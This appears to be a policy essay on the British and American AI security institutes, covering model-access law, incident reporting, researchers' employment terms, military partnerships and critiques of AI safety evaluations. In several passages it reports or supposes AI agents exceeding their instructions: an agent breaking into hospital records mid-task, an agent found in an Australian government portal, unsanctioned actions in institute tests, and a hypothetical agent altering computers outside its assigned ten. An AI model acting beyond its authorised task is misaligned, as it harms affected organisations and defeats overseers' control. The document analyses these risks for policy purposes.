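In February 2025 Peter Kyle told The Times that the British government would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Britain has not passed such a law. In the United States, the bill to give the center a statutory basis would not let it compel tests either.

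Narayan has defended relying on existing regulators. When an MP asked him in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, he pointed to rules that apply when people use AI and to new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). He has also told a committee that the institute "complements" the regulators and talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator (oral evidence published by UK Parliament). This arrangement gives regulators better advice about products on the market, but it does not help the institute obtain a model that a company has not yet released.

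In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His October speech was firmer. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the Cabinet Office release that accompanied it committed the government to much less:

| Subject | What the government promised in October 2026 |
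|---|---|
| Loss of control | To "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules for essential services |
| Serious incidents and near misses | To consider how organisations could identify and report them |
| AI verification, meaning checks on developers' claims about their systems | To give details of its support "in the coming months" |
| Model access | No new legal right |

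Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and might apply to the "victims", such as hospitals and utilities, rather than to AI companies.

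Polo's reading of the October text is accurate, and later announcements support her suspicion about reporting. The 24-hour reporting duty applies to the services the bill covers. According to 10 Downing Street, ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to government services.

Tracking loss of control depends heavily on who has to report incidents. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records while working on an unrelated task. The hospital sees an intruder and reports a cyberattack. Only the developer has the logs that show whether a person told the agent to do it. If only hospitals had to report, the statistics would be good on break-ins but poor on AI systems that exceed their instructions.

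A duty on developers would be better, if they monitor their agents closely enough to notice. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months to detect and disclose OpenAI's agent in an Australian government portal. He sells security products, but the Australian case supports his point.

Compulsory access would go further. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the software firm Datactics, proposed that Britain make transparency about models a condition of operating there, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Such a law would give the institute a way to respond when a company refuses it access to a model sold in Britain. It would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

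Parliament could require companies that sell any product in Britain to submit all their frontier models. If Washington then forbade them to comply, they could not obey both governments, and might leave Britain, the smaller market. The British government is also investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI firms and hardware, but British developers will need years, at best, to make models that rival the American ones.

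When a journalist asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, he said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). A law on model access would test that promise. It might also set the two institutes against each other, because the tasks Lutnick gave the American center in 2025 included resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

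## Does working through an institute answer the objections to working for a military?

Some people refuse military research because they won't take orders from an armed force, some because they object to secrecy, and some because they fear their work will help to kill people. Working for a civilian employer removes the first objection. The terms a researcher signs determine how much secrecy she accepts and how much say she keeps over the use of her work.

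### The terms

Most technical staff at the British institute earn between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* for people who want to work on controlling future AI agents. New staff must pass a criminal record check and a baseline security check. Some jobs require much more vetting, and UK AISI's *Careers* page lists how many years of recent residence in Britain each level usually requires.

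| Level of vetting | Usual UK residence | Example at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Not given | Required for work on controlling agents |
| Counter Terrorist Check | 2 years or more | Strongly preferred for the same work |
| Security Clearance | 2 years or more | Research scientist, strategic awareness |
| Developed Vetting | 10 years or more | Research scientist, chemistry and biology |

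The vetting gets stricter as the work gets closer to weapons. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but it expects to fill the chemistry and biology post largely with UK nationals. UK AISI's *Research Scientist* notice also makes continued employment in that post conditional on keeping the clearance, so its holder could lose her job over a vetting decision unrelated to her science. UK AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting later.

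The Alan Turing Institute, which has a defence and national security team, advertised a security research job that requires eligibility for Developed Vetting. It also looks for candidates with publications or open-source tools. A researcher at that level of clearance goes through the same vetting there as at a government AI safety institute, and a defence-related employer may still value published work.

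UK AISI promises its staff "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". This protects them from commercial deadlines, but not necessarily from pressure by a minister or Dstl. Staff who study loss of control may also deal with security agencies. In a job notice for work on AI agents, UK AISI says it expects the successful candidate to work with national-security officials on possible interventions.

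People whose ideas fall outside the institute's agenda can still send them in. The institute may then contact them about a job there or in "a related government team", which could be anywhere in government. Someone who wants to avoid defence work would need to ask which team it is.

The institute also offers "opportunities to publish", which is weaker than a right to publish. Its staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. A researcher can complain if an instruction breaks the Code, but a lawful task for Dstl probably wouldn't break it, however much she disliked the work. If her complaint fails and she still can't carry out the instruction, she has to resign.

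A secondee, who comes on loan from a university or company, usually has a job to return to and can leave more easily than permanent staff. She should find out before she starts whether her home employer or the government decides what she can publish.

Researchers on the institute's grants have the most freedom. Applicants to the Alignment Project proposed their own research, which had to help mitigate risks from misaligned AI. Funded researchers remain employees of their own organisations. The institute can withhold payment if they miss milestones, but it has no obvious way to give them a different task.

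Other grants can leave more terms unsettled. *AICRAFT*, an announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, offered to test alignment researchers' ideas with money from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Participants would receive a final report. One reader asked who would own the data and code, and what a researcher would have to go through before publishing. Researchers considering such money need those answers before they share an idea.

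The American consortium works differently because only organisations can join. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* require each member to name everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly. A new team member can't take part until NIST signs an amendment.

NIST also controls how members describe the consortium. They may use a fixed paragraph, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse products. NIST threatens "appropriate action" against members who go further. They may repost news about NIST's AI work only if it came from NIST, and they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for review and clearance. The rule doesn't specify whether it covers every opinion article on AI or only those about the consortium. On a broad reading, a university laboratory in the consortium would need NIST's permission to criticise NIST in a newspaper.

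Some members may work on national-security research in separate groups. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone decides who joins these groups, and members face additional security requirements that NIST planned to settle after the launch.

| | British staff | British secondee | British grant-holder | US consortium member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
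| Topic | Institute's agenda, with some room for new ideas | Depends on the post | Researcher's own proposal, within the fund's aims | NIST's task groups |
| Vetting | Baseline check up to Developed Vetting | Depends on the post | Due diligence | NIST screening, and more for national-security groups |
| Publication | Needs official permission | Depends on the secondment agreement | Expected, on terms that vary by funder | Fixed statement about the consortium, and NIST clears opinion articles |
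| Leaving | Resign, but keep official secrets | Return to the home employer | Give up the remaining payments | Ask the organisation to remove her name |

### One project in three places

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests whether an AI agent stays within its authorised task. She simulates a network of fifty computers, tells the agent to repair ten of them, and counts the runs in which it changes any of the other forty. The agent does so in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%.

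| | In the British institute | On an institute grant | In a defence laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The researcher and her managers, within the agenda | The researcher, if reviewers approve | The ministry, probably because a unit wants to use such an agent |
| Who reads the result | Colleagues, officials and perhaps the agent's developer, then the public if the institute publishes | The institute, then the public | Cleared staff who need it |
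| Who may use it | Any part of government that receives it, and everyone after publication | Everyone after publication, including armed forces | The ministry and whoever it shares the result with |

The institute's result may also travel abroad, since UK AISI lists sharing findings with allies among its activities.

A commander planning to use the agent ten times would want to know the chance of at least one unauthorised change. If the runs are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The researcher in the defence laboratory is the most likely to know how often the unit will use the agent, and whether the other forty computers belong to the army or a hospital. Her result is also the most likely to change a military decision.

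A researcher on a grant has more control over the question she studies and who reads the answer, but little control over how it is used. Suppose she finds a training method that cuts the rate of stray changes from 7% to 1% per use, which lowers the chance of any stray change over ten uses to about 10%. That could let a hospital trust its repair agent more and a military hacking unit trust its attack agent more. Once she publishes the method, anyone can use it without her permission. Working outside the military answers her objection to taking orders, but if she objects to helping with attacks, she has to decide whether to do this research at all.

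### What researchers object to

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that their opposition to military work depended heavily on the task. While 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Some 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. The researchers also placed relatively low trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked, whereas the American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy actors. The survey is old, and opinions may have changed since armed forces began buying chatbots, but it suggests many researchers would consider the purpose of an institute's work before considering who runs it.

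More recent debate has centred on AI companies. In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher responded to the company's deal with the Pentagon in a Windows on Theory post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He wrote that he would rather AI companies concentrate on science, health care and education before working on weapons or spying. If somebody had to do such work, he preferred that it not be his own company.

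Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, responded to the same deal by urging 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, to remove OpenAI jobs from its listings. Another commenter there pointed out that 80,000 Hours had ranked weapons research sixth among the most harmful jobs. A contributor to the forum discussion *Would it be good or bad for the US military to get involved in AI risk* guessed that more engagement from national-security officials would be good, but accepted that safety advocates could explain the risks badly and make officials less receptive.

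Few writers discuss the institutes as a middle path. Most of the arguments below come from debates about company contracts, DARPA grants and weapons work, or from general criticism of the institutes.

### Civilian command and the civilian label

The British institute's stated purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and its recruiters appeal to people who want to work in the public interest. Its researchers report to civilian managers and ministers, so working there fully answers the objection to serving in a military chain of command.

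Critics of military influence on research want much stronger separation from the military than a civilian manager provides. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that defence institutions are eroding the boundary with civilian AI research through funding, infrastructure and staff. It calls for institutions to disclose military money and affiliations, to keep civilian and military people, models, infrastructure and funding apart, and to involve researchers in defence work only if they opt in.

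The British institute meets part of this standard. It has publicly named Dstl as a partner, and no defence ministry helps fund the Alignment Project. But its scientists work with Dstl's on dual-use science, so it does not keep civilian and military staff apart. The civilian label would mislead a chemist who joined without knowing this, though it is much less misleading for a mathematician on a grant.

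In the United States, the civilian center has partnered with military sponsors. It runs AI Forge with DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science. AI Forge appears to carry out the DARPA programme that the AI Action Plan proposed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, invites safety researchers to take part. Eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies helped define the programme's research problems.

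GovSignals, a site that tracks government contracts, lists thirteen government sponsors, including Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The center and NSF are the only sponsors outside defence and intelligence. Selected universities receive twelve-month awards and demonstrate their results to a governing council.

NSF acknowledges the programme's military purpose, explaining that industry neglects some national-security problems because they have no immediate commercial use. The programme is also more open than some defence research. According to Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, participants are expected to share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. But the participants include the armed forces, so a university team would be working on their problems and showing them the results. Having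 two civilian sponsors therefore doesn't make the programme a meaningful middle path between civilian and military work.

A civilian institute also still serves one country's government. In Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, a critic argues that the center's turn to national security divides countries in their research agendas as well as their governance. A scientist who objects to helping one state gain an advantage over another has the same problem in a civilian institute as in a defence laboratory, though usually in a milder form.

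### Influence from inside

Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, makes the case for joining in *Why I joined AISI*, arguing that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced. Before joining, he led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Irving's later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, describes what he thinks the job achieved. In his first days he helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He also reports that the institute's test results for Anthropic's Mythos model were widely read in the British and other governments, and that much of the institute's influence was out of public view. In his experience, success also earned the institute more freedom from ordinary government procedure.

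Irving has first-hand evidence, but he is not neutral. He loved the job, planned to stay on as an adviser, and used the essay to recruit his successor. His examples all concern policy on civilian AI, and he does not discuss military work. His account therefore supports joining the institute to influence ministers and AI companies, but it is not evidence that the institute influences armed forces. Public evidence for that is thin.

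He also no longer thinks, as he did when he left DeepMind, that most of the technical safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take", because safety teams in companies tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies and independent groups can try others. He was leaving the institute, for family reasons, to start an alignment nonprofit. The institute is one independent group among several, so a researcher who mainly wants to pursue neglected ideas doesn't need a government job.

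Defenders of military-funded alignment research often argue that refusing to take part does little good, because governments will use AI anyway and less careful people will test it if careful ones stay away. This argument is persuasive when few people can do a job well, but weak when a capable replacement is available. It also needs limits, since a weapons designer could otherwise use it to justify almost anything.

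The British institute seems to have little trouble recruiting. Its careers page has recently shown no open technical roles, so if a researcher declined an offer, another good candidate might well take the place. The American center needs skilled evaluators more but is less able to protect them, as the removal of Collin Burns after four days showed. In both countries, a researcher's presence makes a difference if she would do something her replacement wouldn't, such as insist on publishing an awkward result or resign over a bad one. The replacement argument gives her little reason to join if she would run the same tests and sign the same report.

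### AI Now's critique

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the British institute's new direction on the day ministers announced it. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She was right about the direction, but the shift may have begun earlier, since Peter Kyle told MPs that the British institute and Dstl already worked closely together.

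Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers of frontier AI in defence, including the chance that an enemy could extract sensitive data from a model. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators independent of industry.

Two months later, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explained why they distrusted the usual tests. They began with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide which risks to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

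Starr also distinguished between total harm and harm to each individual. Disabling one person for a year does the same total harm as disabling 365 people for a day each, but it is worse when judged by what happens to each individual. Starr believed that democracies use both measures and that military organisations lean towards the total. A civilian who might suffer all of the harm therefore has a strong interest in who sets the acceptable risk.

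For Khlaaf and Myers West, a proper safety assessment goes in this order:

1. A democratic process decides how much risk is acceptable in a particular use.
2. Engineers identify how the system could cause harm in that use.
3. They gather evidence that the remaining risk is below the limit.

In their view, AI companies and safety organisations skip the first step and replace the others with general tests of capability. They compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They also object that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established fields and changed their meaning. An official who knows the older meaning might approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

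Engineers use numerical grades for this. On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West cite, the lowest grade allows a safety function to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows between 0.001% and 0.01%. The 7% in the hypothetical example would fit only the lowest grade. Even 200 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about 1.5%, and showing a rate below 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 such runs. The comparison is loose because these grades apply to specific safety functions, but it explains why a few hundred successful tests would not satisfy a safety engineer.

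The paper's military example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. Faulty intelligence could then feed into other targeting systems, and the errors accumulate. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 90% of the time, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. These errors could kill civilians, but a misuse evaluation would not look for them because nobody in the chain is misusing the model.

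Critics of the security label have a strong case here. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which covers harm in general, from security, which usually involves an attacker, and warns of a "potentially dangerous narrowing". A mistranslation, for example, has no attacker, so researchers who want to protect civilians from careless military use would find little in the institutes' weapons and hacking tests that addresses their concern. The British institute studies overreliance on AI, which is closer to that concern, but its main work isn't on targeting systems.

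Other parts of the critique fit the institutes less well. Khlaaf and Myers West say the British institute takes a similar approach to a Pentagon task force that evaluated foundation models for military use. But ministers never meant the institute to declare systems safe, and there is no documented case of either institute doing so for a military system, because both have been too far from those decisions.

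The British institute's sketch of a safety case for an AI agent also meets some of the critics' demands, because it covers a specific agent in a specific setting. It still lacks a limit on acceptable risk set by someone outside the field.

The critics' dismissal of loss of control has held up less well. In April 2025 they called claims about AI systems undermining their operators "speculative". The unsanctioned actions in the British institute's tests happened fifteen months later. These incidents don't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but any safety engineer, including one using the critics' preferred methods, would have to count them among the hazards of an AI agent.

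Khlaaf's demand for independence from industry is harder to meet than it sounds, because the institutes still need companies' consent to test unreleased models.

### Classified knowledge and secrecy

A researcher working on chemical and biological weapons needs knowledge that governments keep secret, and she can get it from the British institute, a civilian employer.

Much research on loss of control doesn't require access to secrets. Irving recalls that when the institute began studying AI control, no developer had safeguards, so one group of researchers simulated defences and another attacked them. A university team with enough computing power could do the same. Access to secrets is therefore a poor reason to join the Control team, though it is a good reason to take the chemistry and biology post.

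Khlaaf and Myers West object that secrecy protects bad evaluations. Companies keep their models confidential and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can see neither the product nor its effects. Khlaaf was still worried in March 2026, when she discussed OpenAI's Pentagon deal in comments that the AI Now Institute republished. She called existing safeguards "deeply lacking" for surveillance and high-stakes decisions.

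A cleared researcher in an institute can partly replace the outsiders who can't see secret work. She can tell a developer that a safeguard fails and warn officials who rely on it, but if they ignore the test, she can't show it to a journalist. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published test for nerve agents could help someone make them. The institutes could still publish the number of tests, the standard for passing and the names of outside reviewers without revealing the questions. A researcher could reasonably make publishing these details a condition of joining.

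### Findings that help an attacker

To measure how well a model can hack, an evaluator has to get the best performance out of it, for example by giving it tools and improving its instructions. If she succeeds, she can warn defenders, but she has also shown how to make the model a better hacker, and her partners may include agencies that break into foreign networks.

Few people have made this objection to the institutes specifically, though it follows from the usual objection to weapons research. The British arrangements give it some support. The Alan Turing Institute has an Offensive Security Unit that belongs to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, one of the AI Security Institute's partners. Research on defending AI systems and research on attack are therefore close together in the partnership, though this doesn't show that the unit uses the AI Security Institute's findings.

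The objection is weaker for test scores than for methods. A model's score on a hacking test would be of little use to the NSA in an attack, while a set of tools that doubles the model's success rate would be much more useful. A researcher could publish or share the score while restricting the tools, but inside government she might not control who receives the tools.

Defenders also need these findings, because they have to know what the models can do before deciding how to use them. The British government, for example, has used frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. It has good reason to publicise such results and to keep quiet about its own attacks, so the public record may make defensive use look more common than it is. Outsiders cannot determine how much of the use is defensive and how much is offensive.

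States could limit offensive use by agreeing on restrictions and checking each other's compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI researchers should lead the technical work on this, drawing on experience with nuclear weapons. Inspectors would need to verify what a military system can do without learning all its secrets. The institutes face a similar problem when they test a company's model. A researcher could do this work to address military AI directly and try to restrain it, but she would need governments that want an agreement.
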